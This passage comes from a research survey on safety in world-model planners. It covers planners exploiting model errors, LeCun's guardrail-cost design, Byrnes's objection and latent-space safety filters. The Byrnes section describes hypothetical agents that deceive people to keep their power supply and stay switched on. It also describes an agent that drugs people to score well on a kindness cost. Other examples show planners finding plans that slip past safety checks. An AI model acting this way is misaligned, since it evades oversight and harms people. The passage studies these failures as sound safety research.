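Planning alone didn't beat imitation, and the gains came from the collision penalty and further learning. Adapting only the predicted motion, not the reward and risk estimates, gave a score of 0.72. All five versions learned from staged failures, so the table doesn't show what the original failures contributed. DreamerV3, trained on the same recordings without the expert's labels, scored 0.82, statistically tied with SAFER, so good data may matter more here than this particular planner. The simulator gave all these systems a bird's-eye view that a real car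 doesn't have.

Qu and colleagues also prove that even if a model's errors average zero for every candidate, it overestimates the candidate the planner picks, on average by at least the regret.

On recorded crashes, the collision predictor put the chance of a collision above 50% in at least 95% of cases during the last second before impact. When the finished planner crashed, the predictor had given such a warning within the last 1.6 seconds in only about 5% of cases. The recorded crashes came from the training data, which made them easier to predict. But the planner also avoids plans that the predictor marks as dangerous, so the crashes that remain are mostly ones the predictor missed.

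*Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025) likewise retrains a world model on the trajectories its planner produces. This corrects the model's errors in the states the planner visits, which depend on the planner's goal. Training on its own driving improved SAFER's score in towns where it had practised but not in two new towns.

### When the goal changes

A certificate for one goal doesn't apply to another, because whether a model is exploitable depends on the task. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* defines exploitability relative to a task for the same reason. The remedies differ in how much work must be redone for a new goal.

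| Remedy | What stays the same | What a new goal requires |
|---|---|---|
| CURE | The recordings and the estimate of how often they show each action | A new utility formula, new error estimates and certificates, and perhaps new clips |
| Pessimistic scoring of predicted outcomes | The ensemble and its disagreements | A new cost, and perhaps a different λ |
| The check by Tian and colleagues | The network that reads back movements | A new goal image, and perhaps a different penalty weight |
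| The error measure by Wang and colleagues | The recorded errors in each number | A new list of the numbers that matter |
| SAFER | The predicted motion and collision risk | A new route if only the destination changes, otherwise new expert labels |

For CURE, the recalculation can take little work. If the goal is a new position for a block, a program can compute the new utility of every old clip from where the block ended up. Robot time is needed only if the new goal makes the planner favour actions that the recordings rarely show. A goal image is harder to handle because the distance between encodings can be a poor measure of utility, and the certificate can't show that the formula rewards the wrong thing.

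Pessimistic scoring and the read-back check adapt most easily to a new goal because they test whether a predicted movement is believable, whatever the goal. In the three-push example, moving the goal 4 cm to the left changes the predicted costs to 2.8, 2.1 and 4.5. The same disagreements raise them to 2.9, 2.2 and 6.0, and the planner correctly chooses B. But neither method can supply missing knowledge. If the only way to reach the new goal is a hard shove, a cautious planner will avoid that shove until someone records what hard shoves do.

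Wang and colleagues tried and failed to learn from data which numbers matter, so a person has to identify them for each new task. SAFER depends on people differently, since its expert's values describe good driving toward a route drawn on the map. A user can redraw the route, but would need an expert that can judge a different task, such as following another vehicle at a distance.

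## Safety limits supplied as costs at planning time

SAFER's driving planner subtracts a penalty for predicted collisions from every plan's score, whichever route the car has to follow. Yann LeCun wants to build general-purpose agents on the same principle, an approach he calls objective-driven AI. A user would set the goal, and the agent would plan toward it with a world model, subject to fixed safety costs called guardrails.

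### LeCun's design

LeCun (2022) proposed the design in the position paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*. Most of the design is the planning loop from the first section. Another module, the configurator, sets up the world model, the cost and the other parts for each task, as LeCun (2023) explains in slides on objective-driven AI.

Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* divides the cost into two parts. The intrinsic cost is hard-wired, so training can't change it, and it covers immediate harms such as damage to the agent or "violation of hard-coded behavioral constraints". The critic is a network that learns to predict future intrinsic costs. There are also costs for the task at hand. In simplified form, the planner minimises

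total cost = task cost + λ₁ · guardrail₁ + λ₂ · guardrail₂ + …

over the predicted states, where each λ is the weight of a guardrail. A new task changes only the first term. V-JEPA 2-AC realises part of this design, but its cost contains only the distance to the goal image.

LeCun has since left Meta and founded AMI Labs, which is developing JEPA world models (Nam, 2026, *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model*). He discussed guardrails again in Seoul on 12 October 2026, as reported by the Chinese financial news site 金融界 in *图灵奖得主杨立昆：AI下一阶段突破将来自世界模型* (2026). He said that users can get around a language model's safety rules with the right prompt, and that fine-tuning can't fully prevent this. He said a goal-driven system could instead check safety constraints before it acts. He acknowledged that this is not simple to build, but considers it an engineering problem.

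The best argument for this design is that it keeps the goal and the limits separate from what the agent has learned. A user can change the goal without retraining, and the same limits apply to goals that nobody anticipated. Developers can also inspect the planner's predictions and costs to find the source of a failure, which they can't do with a policy. For example, if a robot breaks a glass, the guardrail was badly written if the planner predicted the breakage and gave it a low cost, but the world model was wrong if the planner predicted an intact glass.

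In *Safety Implications of LeCun's path to machine intelligence*, Vendrov (2022) expects safety work on such agents to resemble work on self-driving cars. Engineers could understand and debug each component separately, but they would still need to test extensively how the components interact.

If a guardrail is one term in a summed cost, the other terms can outweigh it. For example, if each second of a task costs 1 and a spill costs 10, a careful 15-second plan costs 15 and a 3-second plan that spills costs 13, so the planner chooses the spill. To prevent this, the planner can treat the guardrail as a hard limit and discard every plan predicted to break it. It then needs a safe fallback, such as stopping, for when no plan is left. In LeCun's paper, the configurator can also adjust the intrinsic cost for different situations. The safety terms would have to be exempt from this adjustment, because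 setting a guardrail's weight to zero would switch it off.

### Byrnes's objection: nobody knows how to write the costs

The safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues that specifying the intrinsic cost is itself an open problem (*LeCun's “A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, 2023). His argument is about agents capable of human-level scientific research, not robot arms that move cups.

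Byrnes's first argument is about the drives LeCun suggests including, such as hunger (a low battery), pain and curiosity. If an agent minimises hunger and predicts that people might not recharge it, plans that secure its own power supply will score well, even if they involve deceiving those people. He doubts that removing these three drives would help much. Curiosity may be necessary for learning, and almost any ambitious goal, such as designing a better solar cell, gives an agent similar reasons to stay switched on and acquire resources.

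LeCun also suggests costs that would make an agent kind, such as one that makes human pain unpleasant to it. His paper describes these in only a few phrases, so Byrnes works out how someone might build one. People rate frames of the robot's video from 1 to 10 on questions such as whether nearby humans are feeling joy and whether anyone is in pain. Developers train a network to predict a weighted average of the ratings, then freeze it and make it part of the intrinsic cost. Byrnes imagines an agent that straps people into beds and keeps them on heroin drips. The people are joyful, feel no pain and keep thanking the agent, so the scene could score almost perfectly.

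The search makes this worse because it can exploit errors in the ratings, just as it can in a world model. An agent that can invent new technology could also create scenes unlike any in the rated video.

One of Byrnes's readers pointed out that LeCun's cost module would take the world model's encodings as input, not raw video. Byrnes agreed that this might help the ratings generalise, but people would then have to label encodings they can't interpret. The encodings would also change as the world model learned, while the cost module stayed fixed. Freezing the encoder, as V-JEPA 2-AC does, keeps the encodings from changing but stops that part of the system from learning. Another reader proposed networks that translate the world model's states into text for people to check, and *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form* (2023) suggests changes to the architecture. Byrnes also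 considers a penalty for unfamiliar plans, which he finds promising, but he expects the obvious versions to cripple an agent's ability to learn new things or do research.

Byrnes shows that one plausible reading of a vague passage would fail, but he doesn't rule out every possible cost function. He thinks a solution probably exists, since human brains sometimes produce kindness. But the proposal's supporters have to show that it would work, and LeCun's recent statements don't do that. In the interview *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026), he said that the AI agents in recent security incidents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do" and blamed badly designed sandboxes. Better sandboxes would help, but an agent doing harm while doing exactly what it was asked is the kind of failure Byrnes describes.

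The objection has less force for a limit such as "don't spill", because people can recognise a spill in a picture and label it.

### A correct guardrail and a wrong prediction

The planner can apply even a perfectly written safety limit only to predicted outcomes. In a hypothetical example, a robot must lift an open bag of sweets as quickly as possible, with a hard limit against spilling.

| Lift | Time | Predicted outcome | Real outcome |
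|---|---|---|---|
| Slow, from the open end | 8 seconds | no spill | no spill |
| Fast, from the closed end | 3 seconds | spill | spill |
| Fast, from the closed end, with a twist | 3 seconds | no spill | spill |

The developer wrote the right guardrail, which rules out the second lift. The planner complies with it and chooses the third lift because it is faster than the first.

How often this happens depends on where the plans come from. Suppose every fast lift spills, and the model has an independent 2% chance of missing each spill. If a person proposes one fast lift, the guardrail stops it 98% of the time. If a planner considers 100 fast lifts, there is an 87% chance (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰) that at least one gets through, and the planner will choose it over the slow lift. A guardrail that reliably checks actions proposed by someone else can therefore fail when a planner searches for actions that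 pass it.

V-JEPA 2-AC's limit on the size of each movement avoids the problem because the planner checks the command itself and needs no prediction. But a limit on commands is the same whether a bag is open or sealed.

### Safety filters in a latent world model

*Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) tests a related idea on a real robot. Its safety filter checks actions proposed by a person or a policy and overrides the dangerous ones. Like a safety cost in a planner, the filter applies a fixed limit to predicted states, whatever the task.

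People first label recorded images as safe or failed, and a classifier ℓ learns to give failed states a negative number. That isn't enough, because a failure can become unavoidable before it is visible. If the robot yanks the bag up by its closed end, the sweets will fall out whatever it does next. The filter therefore learns a second function,

V(z) = min{ ℓ(z), max over a of V(z′) }

where z is the current encoding and z′ is the one the world model predicts after action a. If the scene looks safe now, with ℓ = 0.6, but the best available action leads to a state with V = −0.3, then V is −0.3 and the robot is already bound to fail. V is learned by reinforcement learning inside the world model, so the robot doesn't have to spill anything more to learn it. When a proposed action would lead to a state with V below a small threshold, the filter replaces it with the action that keeps V highest.

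In a simple simulation where a car had to steer around an obstacle, the filter worked from images and kept the car safe for 240 of 250 starting positions. A version given the car's exact position kept it safe for 246. In a harder simulation, a robot arm had to lift a green block from between two red ones without toppling them. The arm could touch and tilt the red blocks, so a rule against contact would not have helped. Nakamura and colleagues compared their filter with SQRL, which overrides actions when the estimated risk of failure exceeds a threshold. Each row covers 50 attempts.

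| Method | Lifted safely | Toppled a red block | Did neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy alone | 64% | 36% | 0% |
| SQRL, loose threshold | 68% | 28% | 4% |
| SQRL, strict threshold | 8% | 22% | 70% |
| Latent safety filter | 80% | 20% | 0% |

The policy was trained with a penalty for toppling, but it still toppled a block in more than a third of attempts. This can happen when safety is only one term in the training objective. Failures fell from 18 to 10 with the filter, although with so few attempts some of that drop could be chance.

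In the hardware test, a Franka arm handled an open bag of Skittles. The world model was a DINO-WM trained on 1,300 recordings, 150 of which showed someone picking up the bag and spilling Skittles. Nakamura and colleagues trained a deliberately bad policy on demonstrations that lifted the bag by its closed end, with the opening sealed so nothing fell out. When the bag was unsealed, this policy spilled Skittles in 11 of 15 runs without the filter and four with it. In three of those four, only one sweet fell out. The filter didn't interfere with a good policy, which spilled one sweet in 15 runs with or without it.

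The same filter also worked with a human operator, with Skittles bags of other colours and with a black cloth on the table. But when the robot replayed a lift known to cause spills, the filter didn't prevent spills from bags of classic and peanut M&M's, which are stiffer than Skittles bags. Nakamura and colleagues suspect that the image encoder represented the two brands' bags as similar, while the predictor had no data on how M&M's bags move. If so, the fault was in the predictions rather than the rule against spilling, as in the invented example.

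### Treating unfamiliar predictions as unsafe

A world model can wrongly predict that a dangerous action is safe. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, trained a world model on recordings in which a simulated car never entered a dangerous area. When they gave it actions that drove the car into that area, the model predicted that the car would teleport to a safe place. A safety filter that relies on this prediction will let the car drive in.

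Checking whether the predicted scene looks unfamiliar doesn't help much, because the safe place looks perfectly ordinary. Their system, UNISafe, instead measures whether the step from one state to the next is unfamiliar. Five or ten small networks each predict the next encoding as a bell curve, and the uncertainty is

u = H(all the predictions mixed together) − average H(each prediction)

where H measures how spread out a prediction is. If every network predicts the same wide curve, the outcome is random but well understood, and u is zero. If each predicts a narrow curve in a different place, the networks lack data and u is large.

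UNISafe then replaces the classifier's output with

min{ ℓ(z), κ(ε − u) }

where ε is the highest acceptable uncertainty and κ is a positive constant. With ε = 0.4 and κ = 1, a state that looks safe (ℓ = 0.5) but follows from an unfamiliar step (u = 0.9) scores −0.5 and counts as a failure. This is a form of pessimistic planning, except that the uncertainty is a limit instead of a penalty.

Seo and colleagues set the threshold ε using recordings held back from training. In the Jenga experiment, they used 30 recordings, found the uncertainty level that 90% of each recording's steps stay below, and set ε to the 28th smallest of these levels. This limits how often the filter raises a false alarm in familiar situations, but gives no guarantee about how often it misses an unfamiliar hazard.

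In one simulation, an arm pulls the middle block out of a stack of three, and the top block has to land on the bottom one. Each method had 1,000 attempts.

| Method | Succeeded | Failed | Ran out of time | Actions overridden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy alone | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Earlier latent safety filter | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |
| UNISafe, without separating randomness from lack of data | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |

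UNISafe failed half as often as the policy alone, but it overrode more than a third of the actions and still failed one time in five.

The results on a real Jenga tower were much better. Seo and colleagues replayed 50 action sequences that had each brought the tower down. The tower fell in 8% of the replays with UNISafe and in 82% with the earlier filter. The training data included only 90 failures, and a tower can fall in many more ways than that. In the car simulation, the uncertainty check helped when the data contained few failures, but both filters were equally accurate when the recordings included enough random driving.

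If even the safest available action is too uncertain, UNISafe can stop the robot so a person can take over. It stopped the robot when the camera image differed greatly from the training data, but not when only the colour of a block changed. Seo and colleagues note that predictions can also be wrong in familiar situations.

These tests are very small compared with LeCun's proposal. Each real-robot filter guarded against one kind of accident, on one table, during movements that last seconds. His agents would need many guardrails at once, in places nobody has recorded and over much longer plans. The actions in these tests also came from people, policies and recordings, not from a search for ways past the filter, as a planner's would. The tests don't address Byrnes's objection either, because people can label a spilled sweet or a fallen tower from a picture.

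Safety limits also seem harder to change than goals. Nakamura and colleagues point out that their filter has to be recomputed for every new constraint. To stop the arm from crushing the sweets as well as spilling them, someone would have to label pictures of crushed bags, assuming the damage is visible, and retrain the classifier and V. They suggest a version of V that takes the constraint as an input, which would let a user change a safety limit as easily as a goal image.
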